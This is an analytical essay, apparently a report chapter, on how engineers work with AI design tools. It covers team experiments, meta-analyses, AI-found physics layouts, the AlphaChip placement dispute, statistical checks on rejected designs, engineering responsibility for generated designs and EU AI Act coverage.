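In other experiments, the tool contributed its own designs instead of picking between two finished ones. In *When faced with increasing complexity*, Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues (2021) asked students to design drones for increasingly difficult combinations of range, payload, speed and cost. They compared 37 students who had an AI assistant with 33 who worked alone. The assistant offered ready-made drone designs, each optimized for one measure, which students could use or change.

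Students with the assistant submitted more distinct drone layouts, a large difference (*d* = 0.98), and their drones scored higher for quality at the first three levels of difficulty. At the fourth level, the difference in quality was slightly larger than at the third (0.68 versus 0.66) but not significant. Few drones got that far, so the test was weak, and the results don't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit shrank at that level. Nobody met the requirements of the fifth level, with or without the assistant.

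Song's assistant also broadened the students' search, whereas the program in the satellite experiment by Law and colleagues narrowed it. People tried an average of 33 of the 60 possible pairings of sensor and orbit with the program, compared with 45 when they worked alone. This may be because the satellite program tested only small changes, while the assistant made bigger jumps between designs than the students did. But the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

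People in the satellite experiment ranked working with the program as the most helpful arrangement, although one participant found its suggestions distracting when they weren't improvements. Law, Jeong and colleagues later watched 12 people share a design table with a robot arm (*Negotiating the Creative Space in Human-Robot Collaborative Design*). The participants had to negotiate with the robot over the creative direction as well as the physical space.

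Teams can lose more from advice than individuals do, because good teams already have working methods that the tool can disrupt. *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021) tested a deep-learning assistant with teams whose members worked remotely on a problem that changed partway through. The assistant improved the early results of weak teams but hurt strong teams before and after the change. Carnegie Mellon's summary of the research, which involved truss bridges, attributes the harm to mental overload and misplaced confidence, or an "illusion of success".

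Later experiments were more favourable. In *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), teams with AI performed better, adapted better to disruptions and explored more of the design space. In *Adaptation through communication*, teams of people and AI agents designed drone fleets and did about as well as all-human teams after an unexpected change in the constraints. According to Wevolver, the mixed teams had three people and two AI agents, the all-human teams had five people, and the agents couldn't see the change. The mixed teams therefore saved the labour of two people but didn't produce better designs.

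Zhang's finding therefore doesn't apply to all strong teams. The studies used different tools and different ways of communicating with them, and a team that can question an assistant or give it new constraints is better placed than one that can only accept or reject its output. None of these assistants was close to the engineering agents available in late 2026, so the effects may now be much larger or smaller.

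### Evidence from hundreds of experiments

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 74 studies, mostly outside engineering, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

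Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The estimate of the shortfall uses only 171 results, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself.

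The optimizer's curse probably exaggerates the shortfall, because an experiment that compares a human-AI combination with the better of two measured averages will sometimes pick the one that is higher by chance. If people and AI are equally good and the researchers measure each with 30 independent observations, the higher average will be about 0.10 too high. That could explain part, but not all, of a gap of 0.35. An engineer also may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better, and so can't always choose the better one.

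In the 2024 results, people working with AI tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The bracket participants fit the first case because they slightly outscored their tool, while the truss students with the 80% tool fit the second. As tools improve, more design decisions will resemble the truss case, at least for objectives that software can score.

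The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In design, the tool could estimate mass and deflection while the engineer decides how much of one to trade for the other. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages can't predict how a particular engineering team will do.

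### Explanations and feedback

The examples in the bracket experiment made no detectable difference to people's choices. Each example was another bracket from the same set as the suggested one, shown with a picture and a graph of its performance, but its shape, mass and displacement could be quite different from those of the suggested bracket. Fifteen participants said the examples helped explain the suggestions and 14 said they didn't, including one who saw "little correlation between the examples and the part".

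This is weak evidence against explanations in general. With fewer than 30 people in each group, comparing one average per person would reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The examples also gave participants nothing to check, whereas an engineer could use the graph to verify an explanation such as "B is 0.20 kg lighter than E and bends 0.10 mm less."

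Explanations may be useful when people can also check their decisions against the right answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten told participants the right answer after each case. Where people received explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. Where people received both, the combination did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that figure included zero.

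The estimate for explanations combined with feedback comes from only 24 results, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave feedback may also have used easier tasks or more motivated participants. Still, the pattern fits the bracket experiment, where people saw explanations but never learned which of their choices were right. Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that AI helped people more when it gave explanations, though that comparison was with people working alone.

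### Practices to test

An engineer can record a choice before seeing the suggestion. The record shows how well people do alone, which the bracket experiments couldn't establish, and whether advice changed a choice for better or worse. Choosing first might also make engineers stick to their first answer out of pride. The students in Chong's study all chose first, so their results can't show whether it helps.

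A company could test this by asking engineers for a first choice on a random half of its design comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 76% to 81%, it would need about 1,050 comparisons in each half, or 35 engineers making 60 decisions each. It would need more comparisons if each engineer's decisions tend to be right or wrong together.

Tools should also display the trade-off without a recommendation when neither bracket dominates the other and the engineer hasn't set an exchange rate between mass and bending. For B and C, the dashboard would show that C is 0.15 kg heavier and bends 0.15 mm less. In a test, some engineers would see this display, and the rest would see an arbitrary suggestion, B for half of them and C for the other half. Any difference in choices between those two halves would measure the suggestion's influence, without the popularity problem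 in the bracket experiment.

Feedback on past overrides has to cover the design the engineer rejected as well as the one they chose. The team can run a high-fidelity check on both designs whenever the engineer's choice differs from the tool's suggestion. It can also check a random sample of cases where the choice and the suggestion match, since both may be wrong. Results from one engineer accumulate slowly. If 11 of 20 overrides turn out well, the engineer's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%, so a team may need to pool its records before changing how much it trusts the tool.

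The feedback should also separate mistakes from differences in priorities. If the tool suggests C but the engineer picks E, and the check confirms that E is heavier and bends more, the engineer has made a mistake on those objectives. If the engineer picks B instead, the check can confirm the masses and deflections of B and C, but it can't show that the choice was wrong, because B is lighter and C bends less. The feedback should record that the engineer declined to add 100 g for each tenth of a millimetre less deflection, so that a colleague can compare this with the rate the engineer applied to the last part.

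## Finding out whether a rejected design was wrongly rejected

Engineers rarely learn how a rejected design would have performed. If a company picks bracket B over bracket C, it builds and tests B, and nobody looks at C again. Rejecting C was a mistake if C would have served the engineer's own goals better. The engineer may have misjudged how C performs or made a choice that went against those goals, and these two mistakes need different checks.

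### Two kinds of mistaken rejection

Suppose the engineer rejects C because a thin rib looks likely to crack. This is a belief about performance, which a fatigue test can check. If the rib survives and C is otherwise the better bracket for this engineer, rejecting it was a mistake.

In the other kind of mistake, the engineer has the facts right but contradicts their own written limit. Suppose the engineer wrote that they would accept up to 120 g of extra weight for each tenth of a millimetre less bending. C adds only 100 g per tenth compared with B, so picking B contradicts that limit. No simulation will reveal this mistake, but anyone can see it by comparing the choice with the written limit.

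An engineer who would accept only 80 g makes neither mistake by rejecting C, even if every colleague would have chosen it. The company can overrule that engineer, perhaps because its customers need stiffness, but it is then settling a disagreement about goals. Some participants in the bracket experiments may have overridden suggestions because of such a disagreement.

Goals can also change during the work. The engineer with the 120 g limit might pick B because C looks clumsy and customers will see it. That choice is consistent if the engineer adds appearance to the goals and turns down other clumsy brackets too, but not if appearance counts only against C.

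A rejection can also be right even though the stated reason is wrong. For example, the fear about the rib may be unfounded, but the workshop may be unable to machine C. A check therefore has to test the stated reason and compare the rejected design with the chosen one on everything that matters to the engineer.

### Strange designs that worked

LIGO, a pair of American observatories, detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. Each detector sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measures tiny changes in their length. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a software search for better detector layouts. The software was given a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam of light in two. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes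 it, so the software could produce many different layouts by adjusting a few hundred numbers.

Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that if a student had proposed such a layout, he would have said, "No, no, that's ridiculous." But the simulator gave the layout a high score, so the team kept it and tried to understand it.

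To simplify the team's layouts, a program set each mirror to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept that setting if the detector's sensitivity barely changed. It then removed unnecessary gaps between mirrors, and the researchers simplified the most promising layouts further by hand.

After months of work, the researchers recognized a principle in the design. The layout sends the light around an extra three-kilometre path before it reaches the sensor. This probably reduces quantum noise in a way that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier, though nobody had tried it in an experiment.

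Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known about the idea. Krenn and colleagues report much larger gains, up to a factor of 4.2 for their general-purpose detector. However, they compare it with Voyager, a proposed successor to the present detectors, and their main comparison leaves out noise from heat. They did make the comparison more demanding by first tuning more than 50 of Voyager's parameters. Both figures are calculations, and nobody has built the layout into LIGO.

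The second case led to a laboratory test. Two particles are *entangled* when they share a single quantum state, so the results of measuring them are linked. In the early 1990s, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two particles that had never interacted. Krenn's student Soren Arlt later used a program called PyTheus to search for the best way to do this, and it returned an arrangement that looked nothing like Zeilinger's.

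Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was at first "convinced" the program's design "must be wrong." The program had found a simpler arrangement by drawing on another area of optics. Instead of discarding the design, Krenn's team checked it with a separate mathematical analysis, which confirmed that it would work. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked as intended.

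Krenn had been in a similar position with an earlier program, MELVIN, which found 51 experiments for producing a complicated entangled state, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Unleash AI to Devise Unthinkable Experiments*. In 50 of them, one entangled beam ran straight to a detector without meeting any other part. Krenn could calculate exactly what the solution would do but found it "very difficult to intuitively understand". Being unable to explain a design is a good reason to study it but weak evidence that it will fail.

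Odd-looking designs have also worked in ordinary hardware. NASA's three Space Technology 5 satellites, launched in 2006, carried small antennas that looked like bent paper clips and were designed by an evolutionary algorithm. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton reported wireless chips with irregular metal patterns designed by deep learning, and the group manufactured and measured some of them.

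In each of these cases, experts had doubts about the design, or might have had them, but tested it anyway. No expert rejected a design and later discovered that it was better than the one chosen. The cases show that a strange appearance is a poor guide to performance, but they don't show how often engineers reject designs for looking strange.

### Strange designs that deserved rejection

The LIGO project also produced strange designs that the researchers were right to reject. The software normally scored each detector at 100 frequencies across the range of interest. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer, it found designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the scored frequencies because they resonated there. Real gravitational waves also occur at other frequencies, so such a detector would miss many of the signals it was meant to detect. Scoring the design at a few frequencies in between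 would reveal the problem.

A second group of designs failed because of a type of noise that the score left out. Some simplified layouts used very short cavities, in which light bounces between two lightweight mirrors. The researchers calculated that heat in the mirror coatings would cause unacceptably high noise in these cavities. A longer cavity allows a wider beam, which reduces this noise, so they raised the minimum length from 10 cm to 5 m and ran the optimization again.

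A physicist who had rejected either group on sight would have been right. But the same software also produced the design that Adhikari came to admire, so the physicists couldn't tell which designs to trust from the software's record alone. In each case, they found out by calculating something the score didn't account for.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Experts still disagree about AlphaChip, Google's tool for arranging the large blocks on a chip. It learns from a quick estimate of layout quality that combines wire length, density and congestion. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google's processor team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after they were outperforming human experts on the metrics. If those layouts really were better, the team was wrong to reject any of them.

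Google's best evidence for this is a blind comparison from May 2020 on 20 blocks of its own processors. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts by their final measurements, without knowing which method had produced them. Seven other experts reviewed the rankings before anyone revealed the methods. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts and then by two commercial programs. It beat one program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on the rest, and it beat the other on 15 and lost on 1.

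If the first program were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, so that result is suggestive, while the second is strong. But AlphaChip's developers ran the study, and outsiders can't repeat it because the chip blocks are secret. Goldie and colleagues say that software licences prevent them from publishing a comparison with the commercial programs.

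Critics reach the opposite conclusion. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) examined two attempts to evaluate Google's method and concluded that it does worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting the harmful ones.

One of those attempts came from the University of California, San Diego. Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group hadn't run the method as Google published it. The group skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chip blocks. It also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. Goldie and colleagues also objected that the group stopped training too early and tested the method on older chip technologies.

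In late 2025, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) answered most of these objections in a revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. This time the San Diego group started from Google's pre-trained AlphaChip model, used 256 processes, doubled the recommended training and added designs in a newer technology. Annealing still gave shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, and a commercial program did so in all nine, by 9% to 34%. On one large processor design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and the commercial program fewer than 3.

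Some of the new results favour Google. AlphaChip's layouts had smaller total signal delays than annealing's in five of the nine cases, according to the published values (the text gives six). On a design with 532 blocks, the pre-trained model succeeded and training from scratch failed, although annealing's wiring was still 12% shorter than the pre-trained model's. The group's earlier work had suggested that starting positions from commercial software shortened AlphaChip's wiring by up to 10%, but the group found no such benefit in the new test.

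Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped create AlphaChip. They point out that Markov co-wrote one of the two studies under examination and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. By 2026, Markov's article carried an expression of concern from its publisher, which was investigating the article's content and disclosures. Kahng helped develop one of the rival programs and had earlier praised Google's work in a commentary for *Nature*.

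*Nature* has not settled the matter either. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported that the journal had attached a warning to Google's paper and withdrawn Kahng's commentary. A year later the journal removed the warning and published an addendum. Goldie and colleagues say the journal's investigation found entirely in their favour, while Markov says the addendum resolves none of the major concerns.

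There is no head-to-head test of the methods, each at full strength, on modern chip blocks that everyone can obtain. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reported in 2024 that Google didn't supply benchmark results when asked. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told the magazine, "People cannot say the claims are wrong," but added that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by an outside group.

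Chip researchers know how to run such a test. In a conference talk, Madden (2026) described contests in which independent experts check every entry on a shared set of designs. One recent contest covered the same task as AlphaChip. naveenvenkat, a member of the winning team, writes in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* that the team's progress came from repeated measurement on the full set of designs, "not from judging placements visually".

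To settle the AlphaChip dispute, a contest would have to measure the finished chip layout, after all the wiring is in place, and not just quick estimates. In 30 layouts of one design, Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's estimate was only moderately related to final wire length (a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement) and almost unrelated to total signal delay (0.09).

Engineers who choose annealing or the commercial program over AlphaChip for public designs have good evidence for doing so. But outsiders can't tell whether the processor team would have made better chips if it had been less cautious at first about using AlphaChip on Google's own blocks.

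### Why nobody knows how often engineers are wrong

A company learns how often it accepts bad designs by building and testing the ones it accepts. It has no such record for rejected designs. Testing them costs money, and the engineer who rejected them has little to gain, since the most useful result for the company would show that the rejection was a mistake.

People hear about some designs that experts wrongly doubted, but they don't know how many designs experts doubted in total. Suppose magazines report five strange designs that experts doubted but that later proved excellent. Experts would have been wrong at least half the time if they had doubted only ten such designs, but the known error rate would be only at least 0.05% if they had doubted 10,000. Few writers would report the other 9,995, even if someone had tested them all.

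The famous cases also had unusual advantages. Krenn's and Adhikari's software relied on well-understood optics, and their designs had already scored extremely well in a simulator that physicists trusted. There is less reason to trust a strange bracket found with a fast surrogate model, because the search may have exploited the model's errors. Experiments on ignored suggestions mostly measure how often people depart from a score rather than how often the rejected part would have worked better.

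### Testing rejected designs at random

A team can estimate what share of its rejected designs were wrongly rejected by testing a random sample of them. Suppose it rejects 950 designs, picks 60 of them at random and gives each a high-fidelity check. If 3 turn out to be better than the chosen design, the estimated rate is 3/60, or 5%, which suggests about 48 better designs among the 950.

With only 60 tests, that estimate is rough. If the true rate were below 1.0%, fewer than 2.5% of samples this size would contain three or more better designs. If it were above 13.9%, fewer than 2.5% would contain three or fewer. These limits give a 95% range of roughly 10 to 132 designs.

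Finding none doesn't prove that there are none. If a share *p* of the rejected designs is better, the chance that all 60 tests miss them is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

so the rate could still be as high as 5%, or about 46 designs. Twenty tests without a better design would leave room for about 132, and 300 tests for about 9.

Before the tests, the team has to define "better" by writing down its limits and how much of one quality it would give up to gain more of another. It also has to test the chosen design the same way, because that design's original score is probably too high. The person who ranks the results shouldn't know which design the team chose. Google's blind comparison is a good model for this step, whatever one thinks of its conclusion.

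Test errors can make a rejected design look better than the chosen one when it is actually worse. If each worse design has a 2% chance of this, testing 60 of them will produce about one such error on average. A team that finds three designs that look better should therefore test those three again, preferably by a different method.

Who or what rejected the designs also matters. If filters removed 900 of the 950 and a person removed the other 50 after looking at them, a random sample of 60 will include only about three of the person's rejections. The resulting 5% would almost entirely measure the filters. To assess the person's judgement, the team should sample those 50 separately and test perhaps 30 of them.

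A random sample is also a poor way to find the best rejected design, since any given design has only a 6% chance of being in it. The company will build only one bracket, so its loss from rejecting 48 better designs is the gap between the bracket it chose and the best one it rejected, which may be a few grams. The team should therefore record how many designs were better and how much better each one was.

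### Deciding whether to test one doubted design

Sometimes the tool ranks a design highly and the engineer doesn't believe it. The engineer should test it if

*p* × *G* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the design really is better, *G* is what the company would gain by using it, and *c* is the cost of the test, including any delay.

Suppose the rejected bracket is 50 g lighter than the chosen one and otherwise equal. At the earlier example's value of €300 per kilogram, it would save €15 per bracket, or €150,000 over 10,000 brackets. If a physical test costs €6,000, it is worth running whenever *p* is above 4%. An engineer who is 90% sure that the bracket will fail should still test it, because a 10% chance of gaining €150,000 is worth €15,000.

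The rule helps explain why months of study were reasonable in the LIGO case. The volume of space a detector can search grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so a gain of 10 to 15% would let it search 33 to 52% more space. A gain that large justified a lot of analysis, even if there was only a small chance that the strange layout was sound.

This rule assumes that the test is always right. Suppose instead that it passes 5% of bad brackets, and that building a bad one would cost €500,000 in recalls. With a 90% chance that the bracket is bad, the expected loss from wrongly approving it is 0.9 × 0.05 × €500,000, or €22,500. That is more than the expected gain of €15,000, so the company would need a further check before building a bracket that passed the test.

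Running a cheap test first can greatly reduce the cost of investigating doubted designs. Suppose a €200 simulation rejects 90% of bad brackets and never rejects a good one. With *p* at 10%, only 19% of doubted brackets would go on to the €6,000 test, and the average cost would fall to €1,340 per bracket. The probability needed to justify starting an investigation would drop from 4% to about 0.6%. In the entanglement experiment, physicists likewise did the mathematics before building the apparatus.

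The hardest number to estimate is *p*, the chance that the rejected design is better, because the engineer's doubt about the design may be mistaken. A team can ask a second engineer for an independent estimate or check its own record. If designs that engineers had given a 10% chance turned out to be better 30% of the time, the team should use 30% for similar designs. Without such a record, the team can start with the rate from a random sample, but should use a higher figure for a design that the tool ranked near the top than for one from the middle of the list.

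### Recording the reason for a rejection

Checks on a rejected design don't work well if the team has forgotten why it rejected the design. A one-sentence reason written at the time is usually enough, because it shows what kind of claim the engineer was making and therefore how to check it.

| Written reason | What kind of claim it is | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The thin rib will crack." | A belief about performance | Run a fatigue simulation, then a physical test |
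| "The workshop can't make it." | A belief about manufacturing | Ask the workshop for a quote |
| "It's too heavy for the stiffness it adds." | An application of the team's goals | Compare it with the written exchange rate |
| "I can't see how it works." | No claim about performance yet | Remove or change parts in the simulation to see which ones matter |
| "We put repairability ahead of weight." | A statement of values | No test applies; confirm that the team agrees and applies it to other designs |

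The engineer can add a rough probability that the rejection is wrong, which supplies *p* for the testing rule and lets the team check its estimates later. Writing the reason for the rejection before seeing any test result is important because people can easily find a respectable reason afterward.

Recorded reasons for rejection also make a random sample more informative. Suppose that engineers rejected 20 of the 60 sampled designs because they "looked fragile", and that all 3 of the better designs were among those 20. If the reason had nothing to do with the mistakes, this would happen only about 3% of the time. But a team that compares many reasons may find a pattern like this by chance, so the result alone doesn't show that its engineers are too quick to call a part fragile. To check, the team can draw a second random sample from the other designs rejected for that reason, and reconsider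 the whole group if the pattern holds.

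## Approving the chosen design and taking responsibility for it

Before a factory makes bracket C, someone at the company has to approve it. That person vouches for the part's safety, usually after looking closely at a few of the thousands of designs.

### What responsible charge requires

American engineers who design bridges, buildings or water systems for the public generally need a state licence, and they put a personal seal on the plans they certify. They may seal only work over which they had *responsible charge*, meaning that they directed and controlled it. The National Society of Professional Engineers' definition, included in its ethics case *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, requires active engagement "from conception to completion". The engineer must personally make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who do. Someone who only reviews finished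 drawings doesn't qualify.

Many states don't require a licence for employees who design their own company's products, so the person who approves a car bracket may have no licence or seal. The definition is still a good test of whether an approval is meaningful.

An engineer's seal doesn't cover the designs the engineer turned down. An engineer sketching by hand might draw three brackets and never think of the thousands of others that would fit, and nobody would question the seal for that reason. With a generative tool, software does much of the rejecting. If it hides 600 designs because they bend too far, the engineer controls that decision only by having set or knowingly accepted the limit. But a single limit can settle all 600 cases, so a person can direct a search without seeing most of its results.

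An engineer who first gets involved after the ranking is complete is in a much weaker position. Even spending an hour on the top bracket is a review of finished work, which the definition excludes. To meet the definition, the engineer would have to recheck the loads, permitted ranges, limits and weights, and be free to change them and run the search again. The engineer could then reasonably certify that C meets its requirements, but nobody can certify that C is the best of 1,000 brackets after examining only four.

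### An engineer who skimmed the plans

Ethics case 24-2 concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", whose mentor had recently retired. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant, along with plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A drafted both with AI software, including a new drafting tool they had never used.

Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client then found misaligned dimensions in the plans and key safety features missing that local regulations required.

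The society's Board of Ethical Review had no objection to AI as such. In an earlier case, it had allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided drafting, provided they or people under their direction had prepared them. In another, it had criticized an engineer who began offering construction design with no experience of it, relying on a CD-ROM advertised as able to design highways at the click of a mouse. In Engineer A's case, the board compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, question the output, and understand it before accepting it. AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's.

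The board found that Engineer A was competent to do the work but acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the plans. It judged the use of AI for the report partly ethical. The checking was good, but Engineer A had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out technical citations.

The board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though it encouraged engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. This conclusion doesn't fit well with the board's own discussion, in which it argued that AI shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit.

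A client could see the faults in Engineer A's plans by reading them, but a generated bracket can look perfect on a drawing and still bend 25% more than its surrogate model predicted. Reviewing a generated design as carefully as a colleague's drawing may therefore not be enough, and the engineer should also order a high-fidelity check.

### Advice from a state board and from engineering firms

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors explains responsible charge in more detail in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Engineers must oversee all the data that goes into an AI tool. They should take part in both the work in progress and the final review, with authority to change, reject or approve both. They must be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. The board expects detailed records of inputs,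 outputs, processing methods and validation. It advises engineers not to use AI on projects outside their established competence.

Whether an engineer can reproduce the output depends on what counts as output. An engineer can routinely recalculate C's deflection with conventional finite element software, but nobody could repeat a search through a million brackets by hand. A workable reading of the guidelines is that the engineer reproduces the evidence for the chosen bracket and keeps the rest of the output on file. Storing twenty numbers for each of a million designs takes only about 160 megabytes. The guidelines also don't define AI, so it is unclear whether an evolutionary search with no trained model counts as an AI program.

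Engineering firms have received less demanding advice about records. *Leading Through AI Risk*, a 2026 report by the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) Research Institute, draws on interviews with 21 people, including firm leaders, public clients, lawyers, insurers and licensing officials. The interviewees wanted firms to be able to explain how AI contributed, how engineers reviewed its output, which assumptions they accepted or rejected, and how they reached the final decision. They generally didn't want firms to document every exchange with an AI tool.

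Public clients cared little whether a firm used AI. "I care whether the answer is right," one infrastructure owner said. A couple of interviewees had noticed clients adding AI terms to contracts, including disclosure requirements. Under the ethics board's finding, disclosure is good practice but becomes a duty when a contract requires it. The institute chose its interviewees for their experience, so their agreement doesn't measure opinion across the profession.

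The ethics case, the North Carolina guidelines and the institute's discussion of reliability and liability all deal with work that an engineer certifies, not with designs that software generated and nobody examined. An engineer could follow all of this advice and never learn that a filter had removed the best bracket. This gap is reasonable if the lost bracket was only a little lighter than the one the company built, but more serious if it was safer.

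### Whether the EU AI Act covers design tools

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, seems relevant. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

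But the article covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary design tool probably isn't one. The European Commission's *Article 6* has two conditions for classing AI connected with regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of the product or a regulated product itself, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component "is, or is intended to be, part of a product". Software that controls combustion in a gas appliance could qualify, because its failure might cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. A tool used to design one of the appliance's brackets probably wouldn't, because it doesn't become part of the appliance.

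A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes this slightly less certain. It excludes AI used solely to optimize performance in ways unrelated to safety, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Read alone, the second part might cover a tool whose mistake leads to a weak bracket. However, the amended definition still begins with "a component of a product or of an AI system", which a stand-alone design tool normally isn't. The Commission's draft guidelines predate the amendment and don't mention design tools, so a regulator or court could disagree.

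AI can also be high-risk because of where people use it. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a high-risk category for AI used as a safety component in managing and operating services such as water and electricity. A tool for designing a pump bracket wouldn't normally fall into this category.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It takes effect on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, it won't apply directly to AI in aircraft or machinery. Regulators must take its requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

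Extending Article 14 to design tools might not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context cause over-reliance. Awareness alone also has limits, since participants in the bracket experiments estimated the tool's accuracy well and still followed some of its wrong suggestions.

A company has to show that its finished product meets safety law, whatever tools it used to design it. For some products, an outside body examines the design before the company can sell the product. The body reviews the design the company submits, not the alternatives that its software discarded.

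Aviation regulators are working on rules for AI, but part designers may have to wait for specific guidance. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with a general framework and planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt it to each branch of aviation. EASA's terms of reference include amending the regulation on initial airworthiness, which governs the approval of new aircraft designs. But the agency's David Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists "trustworthy AI tools" separately from this rulemaking. In North Carolina, the state's general guidelines already cover licensed structural engineers and apply to both roof beams and water pipes.

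### What testing caught in student jet engines

Approval also depends on what the tests could reveal. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes the JARVIS Challenge, a spring 2026 contest in which MIT gave 31 undergraduates in seven teams four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, with AI as their main engineering partner. The engine was meant to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust and complete five one-minute runs. Students had practically unlimited use of leading language models, along with professional design software and machine shops.

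One team withdrew in the first week, and only two had completed full engine tests by the end of May. One of the two, Fast and Fractured, used AI heavily to compare engine layouts, though none of its members had worked on gas turbines. It was the only one of the three finalists whose small test combustor (the chamber where fuel burns) ignited on the first attempt. But its full engine had to shut down early when the rotor rubbed against the housing and seized.

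The combustor test couldn't have caught that fault, because it didn't include the rotor. MIT's account doesn't give the cause, but rotors generally rub when the narrow gap around them closes, for example because hot metal expands or a part sits slightly off-centre. Engineers can calculate the expansion, but a small assembly error appears only in the engine they build. Similarly, a bench test of bracket C can't show how it behaves when bolted to a vibrating engine, so an approval should record which assembly the team tested.

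The winning team, 811 Crew, knew more about propulsion and largely resisted using AI. Its engine switched successfully to jet fuel and produced net thrust. This doesn't show that AI caused Fast and Fractured to fail. Suppliers repeatedly delayed that team, the two teams differed in experience, and one engine from each is too little evidence to compare methods.

Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that AI can substantially speed up safety-critical hardware work, but that manufacturing still limited how fast it could go. Elizabeth Tupaj of 811 Crew said that AI "can't do design". Within months, OpenAI's hardware project had made that remark largely outdated.

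### Responsibility without control

An engineer can have full formal responsibility for a design but little influence over it. Suppose a manager buys the tool, accepts its default weights and gives the engineer one afternoon to approve the top-ranked bracket. If the bracket breaks, the signature identifies the engineer as responsible, and there is little record of the manager's decisions. The engineer's approval protects the company and the toolmaker from blame but doesn't make the bracket any safer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

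A common argument is that liability gives the engineer a reason to check the design. Legal and insurance professionals told the ACEC Research Institute that liability arises when firms fail to take reasonable care, not simply because they use AI. An engineer who knows this has good reason to refuse to sign without a high-fidelity check, and a manager in a hurry needs that signature.

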